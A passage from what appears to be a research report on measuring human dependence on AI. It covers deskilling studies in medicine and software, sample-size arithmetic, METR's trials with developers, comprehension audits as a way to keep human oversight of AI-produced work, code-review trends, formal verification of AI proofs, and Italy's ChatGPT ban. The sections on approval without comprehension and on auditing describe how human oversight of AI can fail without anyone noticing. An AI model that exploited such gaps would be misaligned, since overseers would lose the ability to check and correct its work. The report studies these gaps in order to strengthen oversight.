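Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Both engineers score about 1.65, so they are equally good at telling faulty changes from sound ones. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would measure a score like this with a standard error of about 0.25, which is precise enough to detect a large shortfall but not a slight decline.

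It is also hard to keep people from using AI during the test. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran several pilot studies with online workers. In the first, 35% of those told not to use AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Without such checks, a test could miss a loss of skill because the people who had lost it used AI.

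### Setting up a fair comparison

The best baseline is a test that people take before they start using AI. Most software firms are too late for that, but they may have old records of how long repairs took or how many defects reviewers caught, which are useful if the work has not changed much. A firm without such records can test its staff now and use the results as the baseline for later years.

A fall from the baseline does not prove that AI caused it, because people also gain experience, get used to the test, or move to harder projects. A control group accounts for most of these changes. Few firms would deny AI to half their engineers permanently, but a firm can introduce it to teams in random order and use the teams still waiting as the control group. If everyone already has AI, the firm can randomly choose some engineers to practise regularly without it, then compare their scores on a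 later unaided test with the other engineers' scores.

Suppose a firm tests its engineers on tracing faults, gives AI to a random half of them, and six months later tests everyone again on new problems without AI.

| Group | Average score before | Average score after, without AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers given AI | 60 | 57 | −3 |
| Engineers still waiting | 60 | 63 | +3 |

The engineers who were still waiting improved by 3 points, so those with AI ended up 6 points below where they would otherwise have been, a gap equal to 10% of the original score. Without a control group, the comparison would have shown only half the effect.

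The number of engineers needed in each group to detect a difference δ is approximately:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × σ<sup>2</sup>/δ<sup>2</sup>

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. σ is the standard deviation of people's changes in score. If scores on each test have a standard deviation of 15 and the two tests have a correlation of 0.6, then σ = 15 × √(2 × 0.4), or about 13.4.

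| Fall to detect | Points (δ) | Engineers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 314 |
| 10% | 6 | 79 |
| 20% | 12 | 20 |

To detect a 10% fall, the firm therefore needs about 158 engineers, and more if some are likely to leave. A firm with 40 engineers could reliably detect only a fall of 20% or more, so finding no significant change would not show that its engineers had kept all their skills. It could detect smaller falls by using longer tests, which reduce the effect of luck on each score, or by pooling its results with other firms.

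### Doctors who went back to working without AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken the skills of experienced professionals comes from medicine, where hospitals routinely record how well doctors perform. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

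Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

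The study had no control group of doctors who never received AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment did not capture.

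That second possibility is more plausible because when the doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials showing a benefit from AI may have compared it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. That could be right, but we would also expect the low rate with AI if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas.

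*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) relays another published objection, that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The first point is weak, because the number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43 and only narrowly missed statistical significance. That fall of about 20% is close to the relative fall in the detection rate. The rate for advanced adenomas hardly changed, but there were only about 90 of them in total, and they tend to be larger and easier to see.

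*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrary result from Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Not every polyp is an adenoma, so these rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

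| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards than before. The inexperienced doctors' results are a poor test of skill loss, because more than a year passed between their first and last phases and they would have improved anyway. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise. So the trial could have missed a loss proportionally almost as large as the one in Poland.

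Both studies were too small to detect modest losses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative fall from a rate of 28.4%, researchers would need about 3,800 examinations in each period. The Norwegian study had just over 1,000 in each phase for the experienced doctors, and the Polish one had fewer.

The two results may also both be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this made them less motivated and attentive on the days without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the doctors had got out of the habit of looking carefully but had not lost the skill. However, the Norwegian averages for the last phase cover several months. If the doctors did badly in their first week without AI and then recovered, the averages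 would hardly show it, although the first week might matter most in an emergency.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall over three years in which they also used it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls this a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for ordinary improvement to hide a loss of skill.

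Skills that people stop using may be more vulnerable. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that didn't use AI for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they could no longer do several routine tasks. The Polish doctors still performed hundreds of colonoscopies without AI, so the study of them is weak evidence of what would happen if no doctor performed one without AI for ten years.

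### Developers who never learn the skill

Beginners who start with AI may never acquire the skills that experienced people can lose. In the best experiment on this, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

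The developers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%, according to Scientific American. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some of them spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Developers' scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Twelve developers who had it write all their code, relied on it more and more, or used it for debugging averaged less than 40%. Twelve others asked it about concepts or had it explain the code it wrote. When these twelve were grouped by how they used it, each group averaged 65% or more, close to the developers without AI. This does not prove that asking for explanations protects learning, because the developers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

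With 26 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.78 standard deviations or larger, and the observed effect was 0.74. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overstate it, so the true gap may well be smaller. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and an hour with a new library is a tiny part of an engineer's training. However, Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which leave people with less to do than the chat assistant in their experiment.

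Other experiments have found effects of various sizes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 participants practised fraction problems with or without AI and were then tested without it. Those who had practised with AI solved 71% of the test problems, compared with 77% for the others. The difference is roughly a sixth of a standard deviation, far smaller than in the Trio experiment.

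In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants diagnosed the root cause of a problem, some with an AI assistant, and then answered questions about it without one. Those who had used AI did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did modestly better. But the questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so someone could do well by remembering the AI's output. The paper warns that this does not measure lasting skill, which would require testing people on a new task.

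Even a short delay before testing can change the measured effect of AI use. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students tried to recall a line from a program they had submitted. Immediately after submission, 85% of those who had worked without AI recalled it accurately, compared with 48% of those who had used AI. Two days later the figures were 65% and 45%, so the gap had nearly halved. To measure lasting skill, assessors should therefore test people again after weeks or months, on problems they have not seen.

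Lost skills are easier to detect than skills that people never learned. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that when someone loses a skill, her earlier assessments show that she once had it. A beginner has no earlier score, so an assessor can instead compare her with people who had the same length of experience before AI arrived, using the same test. If this year's second-year engineers score 45 and those of 2021 scored 60, something has gone wrong with how they learn, unless the firm has changed whom it hires.

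A refresher course can also help to distinguish engineers who have temporarily lost a skill from those who never had it. People usually relearn a skill faster than they learned it the first time, so an engineer who returns to her old level after two days of practice was probably out of practice. One who is still struggling after a month may never have learned the skill.

Beginners who train with AI do not always become less skilled than those who train without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI with doctors who had trained conventionally, and reported that the AI-trained group later got better results. The study covered only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result. Even so, beginners may well learn something when AI points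 out what they missed, though they have little chance to learn when it does the whole task.

None of these studies followed working engineers or scientists for years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such evidence is scarce. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. Companies have usage records for millions of people, but these records do not show what anyone learned.

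### Developers who refuse to work without AI

Researchers comparing work with and without AI need people willing to do without it. METR (2026) found that such people were becoming scarce among software developers. In an early 2025 trial, METR had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. It began a second trial that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

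This time developers seemed to work faster with AI. The returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones took 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR does not trust either estimate. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. One completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. AI would probably have saved the most time on the missing tasks, so METR believes it underestimated the benefit.

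If developers refuse to do a task without AI, even for money, that may itself be a sign of dependence. Perhaps they can no longer do it, or they expect it to be so slow that they would never finish. The share of tasks they refuse is also easy to count, and it might rise before their test scores fall.

But developers who refuse to work without AI may just prefer using it. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, but someone who prefers an Uber can still walk. Another avoided submitting tasks that he estimated would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If similar tasks took him 20 hours before he had AI, he has lost no ability. His estimate may also be wrong, since METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

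METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which could explain some refusals even if developers' skills and preferences hadn't changed. Suppose a developer values her time at $80 an hour and has a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If she keeps the task out of the trial, she does it with AI and without pay, which uses $160 of her time. If she submits it, she has a 50% chance of having to do it without AI. At $150 an hour she gains $70 for each hour she works, so she submits it. At $50 she loses $30 an hour, or $330 on average, so she is better off keeping it out.

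At $50 an hour, she loses $30 for every hour she works. The task would lose her $60 if she may use AI and it takes 2 hours, or $600 if she may not and it takes 20. Her average loss would be $330, so she doesn't submit it. She would still submit a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 3 without, because her average loss would be only $75. Lower pay therefore removes the tasks where AI saves the most time. METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals and that the pay cut probably contributed, but its data cannot separate the two.

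A better test would offer randomly chosen developers different rates for the same work without AI. If nearly all accept $150 an hour, the refusals at $50 were mostly about money. The researchers should also pay some developers whatever they ask to do the tasks they held back, and compare their times with their times on similar work from before AI. Developers who refuse at any price, or who accept and then fail at tasks they used to complete, would be much stronger evidence of dependence.

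Surveys, like counts of refusals, don't show how well people would manage without AI. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners. Most described "functional dependence", the paper's term for making AI part of a routine because it is useful. This report uses "reliance" for that.

Even a preference for AI can turn into lost ability later, because developers who always choose AI get no practice without it. If they refuse to work without AI, the loss is also harder to detect, because researchers cannot put them in a control group. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and tasks that participants cannot choose. An organisation that wants to know how its staff would cope without AI should probably test them during paid working hours and choose the tasks itself.

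### Which skills are worth keeping

Some drops in test scores are harmless. Few engineers can still do long calculations quickly by hand, and hardly anyone minds. Keeping a skill takes time that people could use to learn something more valuable. A firm that tried to preserve every skill its engineers had before AI would lose much of the benefit of using it.

To decide whether to keep a skill, a firm can ask whether anyone would need it if the AI stopped working and no substitute was ready yet. If so, enough people should keep the skill to do the work until a substitute is ready. If not, the firm should ask whether people need the skill to notice when the AI is wrong, or to learn another skill that they must keep. If the answer is still no, the firm can stop maintaining the skill.

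| Skill | Would anyone need it before a substitute was ready? | Do people need it to judge AI's work or to learn? | Who should keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long division by hand | No, since calculators are everywhere | No | Nobody in particular |
| Estimating roughly what an answer should be | Sometimes | Yes, to notice a misplaced decimal point | Every engineer |
| Memorising a plotting library's commands | No, since the manual is enough | No | Nobody in particular |
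| Tracing faults in live control software | Yes | Yes | Enough people to cover every shift |

Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, proposes a similar minimum in *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM. He would make some skills "non-negotiable", among them verifying a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information. People use all these skills to judge other work, including work by AI.

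Gan and Gan point out that an organisation may need few or no skilled people in reserve if it can safely postpone a decision, suspend the service, use a second checker or bring in outside experts in time. It can also hold back anything that looks doubtful. In their simulation, staff who have had no practice catch 21.5% of errors if they wrongly flag 5% of sound work, but 50.6% if the organisation lets them wrongly flag 20%.

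If the firm does need people in reserve, they must be skilled enough to remain adequate until new training takes effect. Suppose unpractised staff lose 10% of their skill each month, and new training takes four months to have any effect. Gan and Gan calculate that staff must start with about 37% more skill than the job requires to still be adequate in the fourth month. So a firm whose staff only just pass the unaided test on the first day of an interruption should expect them to fall short later, unless the work itself keeps them in practice.

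Keeping a skill often costs little, because only a few people need it. If five engineers each spent four hours a week tracing faults without AI, for 48 weeks a year at $100 an hour, their practice would cost $96,000 a year. If it prevented a $2 million loss from an interruption that happens about once in ten years, it would save an average of $200,000 a year. If the interruption happened only once in 50 years, the practice would save $40,000 a year, which is less than it costs.

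A firm seldom knows whether the right number is ten years or fifty. For work where failure would be serious, Gan and Gan therefore describe setting a minimum level of unaided performance instead, and paying to maintain it. In their simulation, requiring staff to catch at least half of all errors without the checker adds no cost with the two less accurate checkers, because staff already meet the requirement. With the most accurate checker, it raises total costs by about 15%, but they remain far lower than with either of the other two.

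## Testing whether people understand what AI has produced

A firm can keep its engineers in practice and still end up with software that none of them can explain. The grid company described earlier had a million lines of AI-written code that nobody had read. If five engineers can each carefully read 200 lines an hour, reading all of it will take each of them 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. They will never catch up if the AI system adds more than 40,000 lines a week.

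A test of unaided skill would miss this problem, because it uses cases the engineers have not seen. To test comprehension, an assessor has to ask people about the systems they are responsible for. Comprehension matters for dependence because partial remedies work only if someone knows which part to disconnect.

### Approval without comprehension

Many organisations try to keep control of AI by having a person approve its work. This gives them control only if the approver rejects faulty work at a higher rate than sound work. Suppose 4% of an AI system's changes are faulty. If an approver cannot tell the difference and rejects 5% of everything, about 4% of the approved changes will still be faulty. If a second approver rejects half of the faulty changes and 5% of the sound ones, that share falls to about 2%. The first approver rejects 5% of all changes and the second about 7%, so their approval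 records would look much the same.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence on why people lose track of what they are approving. AI agents ask for permission so often that people stop paying attention to the requests. Even experienced developers come to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual functions. If the same agent wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Developers also become so unfamiliar with the code that they struggle to fix simple faults.

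Some staff at AI companies describe losing track of the work AI does for them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code anymore, and an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These remarks show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

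### A minimum level of understanding

Nobody can know every line of a large system, so an organisation has to decide how much understanding is enough. Laws on human oversight leave this largely open. In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, which is the least understanding a person in a particular role needs to oversee the AI's work. That person must be able to find errors in plausible output, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and refer a case to someone else. Being good at one of these does not make up for being unable to do another.

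This minimum is lower than full manual skill. A developer may forget a programming language's syntax, but she has to know how the software can fail, why its designers built it as they did, and what its invariants are, meaning the conditions that must always hold, such as that money leaving one account arrives in another. Lin and colleagues suggest testing this by having developers work without AI to diagnose a planted fault or trace the causes of a past incident. Finding an AI's explanation convincing is not enough, because the developer may be unable to reproduce the reasoning when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

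Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight collapses abruptly once understanding falls below the threshold. In routine work the AI makes up for what people don't know, so an organisation might not discover the loss until an unusual failure. The discovery would be sudden, but the loss itself could still be gradual. Suppose an incident involves five components and people can resolve it only if they understand all five. If they understand a random 90% of the system's components, their chance of resolving it is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. At 80% it is 33%, and at 50% it is 3%, so the chance falls quickly but without a sudden drop at any point.

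Lin and colleagues offer no measurements that would show where to set a threshold, so an organisation has to choose one. If its staff cannot reach that threshold, Lin and colleagues recommend that the organisation change how staff use the AI, narrow what they oversee, or give the responsibility to a team that can exercise it.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea of a minimum into a procedure for companies that develop AI, called a comprehension audit. As in a thesis defence, the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to independent experts, without help from AI. If they cannot, the company pauses everything that depends on that work. No company has piloted the procedure.

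The auditors first choose a contribution, meaning a piece of research or engineering that changes the company's products or beliefs. It might be a new way of training a model, or an experiment and its conclusions. It may include hundreds of changes to the code. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much AI did. The auditors can choose contributions that are important or novel, or that show signs of careless review, but they should choose some at random to follow trends.

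The auditors study the code, records and results before notifying the team. They may decide an audit is unnecessary and record why, unless they chose the contribution at random. Otherwise, they call a meeting with too little notice for the team to learn what it should already know. If the meeting does not take place in time, the work goes on hold until the meeting is held.

The meeting might last up to ninety minutes. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. Team members must disclose anything they have learned since they approved the work, because the auditors want to know what they understood at the time. How deeply they need to understand the work depends on the subject.

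| Depth required | Subject |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, the software's behaviour, and how the team reached its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited understanding | The inner workings of AI models, which nobody in the industry can fully explain |

An invented case in the paper shows why auditors need to ask follow-up questions. A team's software runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best-scoring model to other teams. The team lead describes the design well and adds that the ranking leaves out any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where the software does this, a colleague finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore beat a finished one, and nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, although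 people had reviewed every change and all the automatic tests had passed.

At least one person has to be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but nobody has to know everything. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) sets a higher standard for collective understanding, which also requires that members can combine their expertise and renew it when people leave. A team could meet the lower standard even if nobody knew how the parts interact. The fault in the invented case came from the interaction between the scoring and the handling of stopped runs, so auditors should also ask how the parts interact. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that people who build on a former colleague's work should have about two months to learn it if the system is important.

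The auditors then give one of three grades. A team passes if it adequately understands every part they examined. It passes conditionally, with a deadline for improvement, if it has a gap that is in a less critical part or arose because an expert left. It fails if it has a single critical gap or a pattern of smaller ones in an important part. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the team demonstrates that it understands the work. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Individuals should face no penalty, because fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they do not know.

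The team can ask for corrections to the draft report and then appeal to a review board. The restrictions stay in force during an appeal. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team could study before a new one.

These consequences are effective only if the company can still stop without too much disruption, so the audits are most useful early, before much else depends on the work.

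A pass does not mean the work is correct. In another invented case, an engineer gets an odd test result, repeats the test, and reports only the second result. He cannot justify leaving out the first, but he passes because he can explain what he did and recognises the weakness when the auditor points it out. Bodkin and colleagues treat the omission as poor scientific judgment, not a lack of understanding. Other auditors might well grade the case differently. The proposed pilot would measure how often auditors agree by having two of them grade each meeting separately, with a target of at least 90% agreement.

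### How many audits a company needs

Suppose a fraction *f* of a company's contributions would fail an audit. A contribution chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of finding at least one failure is:

*D* = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Solving for *n* gives the number of audits needed:

*n* = ln(1 − *D*)/ln(1 − *f*)

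If a quarter of contributions would fail and the company wants a 99% chance of finding at least one that fails, *n* is ln(0.01)/ln(0.75), or 16.01, which rounds up to 17.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance | Chance that 17 audits find a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 | 99% |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 | 83% |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 | 58% |

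If only 5% would fail, the company would need 90 audits for the same assurance, and 17 audits would miss the problem 42% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues expect a pilot of 22 audits to take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours in total. At that rate, a company would need about eight full-time auditors to complete 90 audits in a quarter.

Auditors can save time by targeting contributions with warning signs. If a quarter of those contributions would fail, auditing 17 of them will almost certainly find at least one failure. The result would not show how common failures are across the company, so Bodkin and colleagues want random and targeted audits reported separately.

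Even if all 17 randomly chosen contributions pass, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 16%.

The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they notice only half, a true rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, and the company needs 35 audits instead of 17. Auditors may also wrongly fail teams that do understand their work. If they do this 5% of the time, 17 audits have a 58% chance of producing at least one failure at a company with no problem. A single failure is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove a general decline.

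Auditors could also weaken the test by choosing several contributions from each team to reduce preparation. Suppose a quarter of teams understand none of their work and the rest understand all of it. If the auditors draw their 17 contributions from only four randomly chosen teams, their chance of finding a failure drops from 99% to about 68%.

Bodkin and colleagues admit that if a pilot found few gaps in understanding, it could not show whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had missed the gaps. To reduce this doubt, the pilot could include some engineers from other teams, who would have two days to study work they had no part in. The auditors would not know who these engineers were. If the auditors passed most of them, the audit would be too easy to cram for.

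### What code reviews show

Audits are expensive, so a company also needs cheaper signs of where understanding may be declining. Bodkin and colleagues propose using records of how people work with AI agents, such as how precisely they specify a task and how long they inspect the output. They also propose using code reviews, in which a colleague reads a change before it becomes part of the software. Open-source projects publish their reviews, so the researchers could test the review-based measure on 2,135 projects from 224 organisations.

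The researchers compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were in common use for coding, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose from about 6,300 lines to 17,700, an increase of 183%. It rose by 202% for contributors with detectable AI use, but it also more than doubled for the others. Some of the others probably used AI too, since the researchers could detect it only from marks such as an AI tool's signature on a change. They found such marks on 17% of changes submitted in the last quarter and call this a minimum for AI use.

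The table leaves out accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. The figures for lines and comments per reviewed change are calculated from the study's monthly totals.

| | January to March 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Reviewers' comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
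| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

People therefore still review most changes. They review changes with detected AI use less often, but this difference disappears when projects are weighted by their number of core contributors instead of their number of changes, so it probably comes from a few projects with many changes.

The review rate for 42 high-volume accounts, each with at least 300 accepted changes in some quarter, fell from about half to 20%. Their share of all accepted changes rose from 5% to 15%. With these accounts included, the share of changes that nobody else reviewed rose from 24% in early 2024 to 32% in June 2026, but the study covered many more projects by then. In the 332 projects active throughout, the share hardly changed, going from 24% to 22%, so the study is poor evidence that established projects have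 stopped reviewing code.

The fall in comments is more robust, because it also appears in those 332 projects. Reviewers made less than half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. But most of this fall comes from changes getting longer, since comments per reviewed change fell by only about a quarter. Each line is probably getting less attention if the extra lines are substantial code, but reviewers may have lost little by skipping them if they are routine tests or program-generated files, which the study also counted.

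The number of comments is a weak proxy for reviewers' attention, even setting aside the length of changes. A careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may leave no comments, while one who skims may leave several about variable names. AI tools may fix small mistakes before a person sees them, and colleagues may discuss the design in a meeting instead of on the review page. Nobody has yet compared comment rates with what reviewers can explain. Bodkin and colleagues suggest using audit results to make that comparison. Until that is done, they would use a fall in comments only to decide which contributions to audit.

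### When checking can replace understanding

The strongest objection to testing people's understanding is that they may not need to understand AI's work if something reliable checks it. Programmers already trust compilers to translate their code into machine instructions, and few of them read the result. A company might similarly let AI systems review each other's code and ask people to look only at what the reviewers flag.

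Lin and colleagues reply, much as Bainbridge did, that reliable systems give people too little practice at handling the rare failure. This does not fully answer the objection, because a good enough checker would catch the rare failure too. Bodkin and colleagues would require human understanding until a company can make a strong, documented case that automated review is safe. Compilers have earned trust because their task is precisely specified, millions of people use them, and some specialists understand them. AI review of open-ended research may have many users, but it lacks the other two advantages.

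Formal verification avoids much of this difficulty because it replaces an AI's judgment with a mechanical check. People or AI systems can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and a computer can then verify every step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that many but not all of the proofs came with Lean versions.

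Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Lean would reject a formal proof that depended on such an error. A complete Lean proof also has no gaps, because authors must mark any unproved step with the word "sorry". Quartz reports that the Lean proofs of ten earlier results, which OpenAI released in August, contained no such marks. A mathematician can know that the formal statement of such a result follows from its definitions and axioms without understanding the proof or trusting the model that wrote it.

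She still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. For example, suppose an AI system proves that a reactor's controller always keeps the temperature below a limit, but the formal statement assumes that the sensors are always accurate. Even if the proof is flawless, the reactor can still overheat when a sensor fails. Someone who understands reactors has to read the statement and notice the assumption. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, which is an advantage of formal verification.

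Lean also cannot show whether a result is new or important, or what else might follow from it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release called it the start of a process, because people still need time to understand the work and connect it to what they already know. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needed a month to understand each family, all 372 families would take 31 years of work.

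People can come to understand an AI-generated result later, though. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that other researchers have already built on an AI-generated disproof the company shared in May. OpenAI also plans to pay for workshops to help people understand major AI-generated results.

But people may also give up some of the reading to go faster. To grow faster, Lean Pool, a public collection of Lean proofs, uses automatic style checks and the judgment of language models instead of the demanding human review at mathlib, the main Lean library. A later version of Lean Pool's page lists 406 projects with almost 15 million lines. Lean still checks the proofs, so the main risk is that a definition does not mean what a later user thinks it means.

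How much this matters for dependence varies with how people use the result. Mathematicians can keep using a correct theorem without AI, as they do with the matrix methods mentioned earlier, but verified software still needs upkeep. When the reactor's operators install a new kind of sensor, someone has to decide whether the old assumptions still hold, write a new statement to prove, and change the controller until the proof works again. If only the AI can do that, the operators depend on it even though every version of their software so far has been formally correct.

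## Measuring what happens when an AI system is withdrawn

Tests of skill and comprehension each examine one thing people would need if an AI system became unavailable. A withdrawal, in which people have to work without the system, tests all of these things at once, along with any spare staff and backup suppliers. A withdrawal may be an accident, such as an outage, or a decision by a government, a supplier or the organisation itself.

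### What a withdrawal can reveal

Suppose the engineering team from the earlier example, which produces 180 units of work a month with AI and has to deliver 150, loses its AI system. Its output drops to 70 units in the first month, then climbs to 95 in half a year and stays there. The depth of the fall is 110 units, or 61%. The level regained is 95 units, so the team never recovers to the 150 it needs.

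Suppose the team moves its work to another company's model and is back at 160 within a week. This shows that the first supplier was easy to replace, but it doesn't show what the team could do without AI. An assessor therefore has to record how much work moved to another AI system, or she may attribute the recovery to the team's skill when it came from the new model.

She should also keep measuring after the system returns. If people only postponed their work, output will rise above normal for a while. If output just returns to normal, the missing work is probably lost.

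### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and people in Italy lost access for four weeks. Researchers could then compare Italian developers on GitHub with those in nearby countries who still had access.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT. This figure counts only releases, finished versions of software that others can install. On a typical day about 2.4% of the developers published a release, and the ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of activity did not change significantly.

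Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this result in a new version of the paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 developers over the first four working days of the ban and finds no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced developers, those with accounts from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced developers produced about as much as before but closed slightly fewer issues (reports of bugs and requests for changes). Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have wasted more of beginners' time than the tool saved, or that it was simply a distraction.

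The two versions reach different conclusions about the same ban partly because they measure output differently. Researchers studying a withdrawal should therefore choose their main measure in advance.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana et al., 2025) tracked 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal throughout Italy's ChatGPT ban and for four weeks afterwards. Measured by new projects, code updates and proposed changes, Italian developers' output fell 6.4% during the ban. Output fell 15.2% among the quarter of them with the newest accounts, while more experienced developers showed no significant change.

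Bonabi and colleagues argue that the four-day study was too short to detect such effects. But in their data the largest fall, about 8%, came in the first week, which covers almost the same days. The studies compared Italy with different countries and selected developers differently, which may explain more of the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues also write that the beginners had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban. This is weak evidence of lasting harm, because the beginners' output did not differ significantly before and after the ban.

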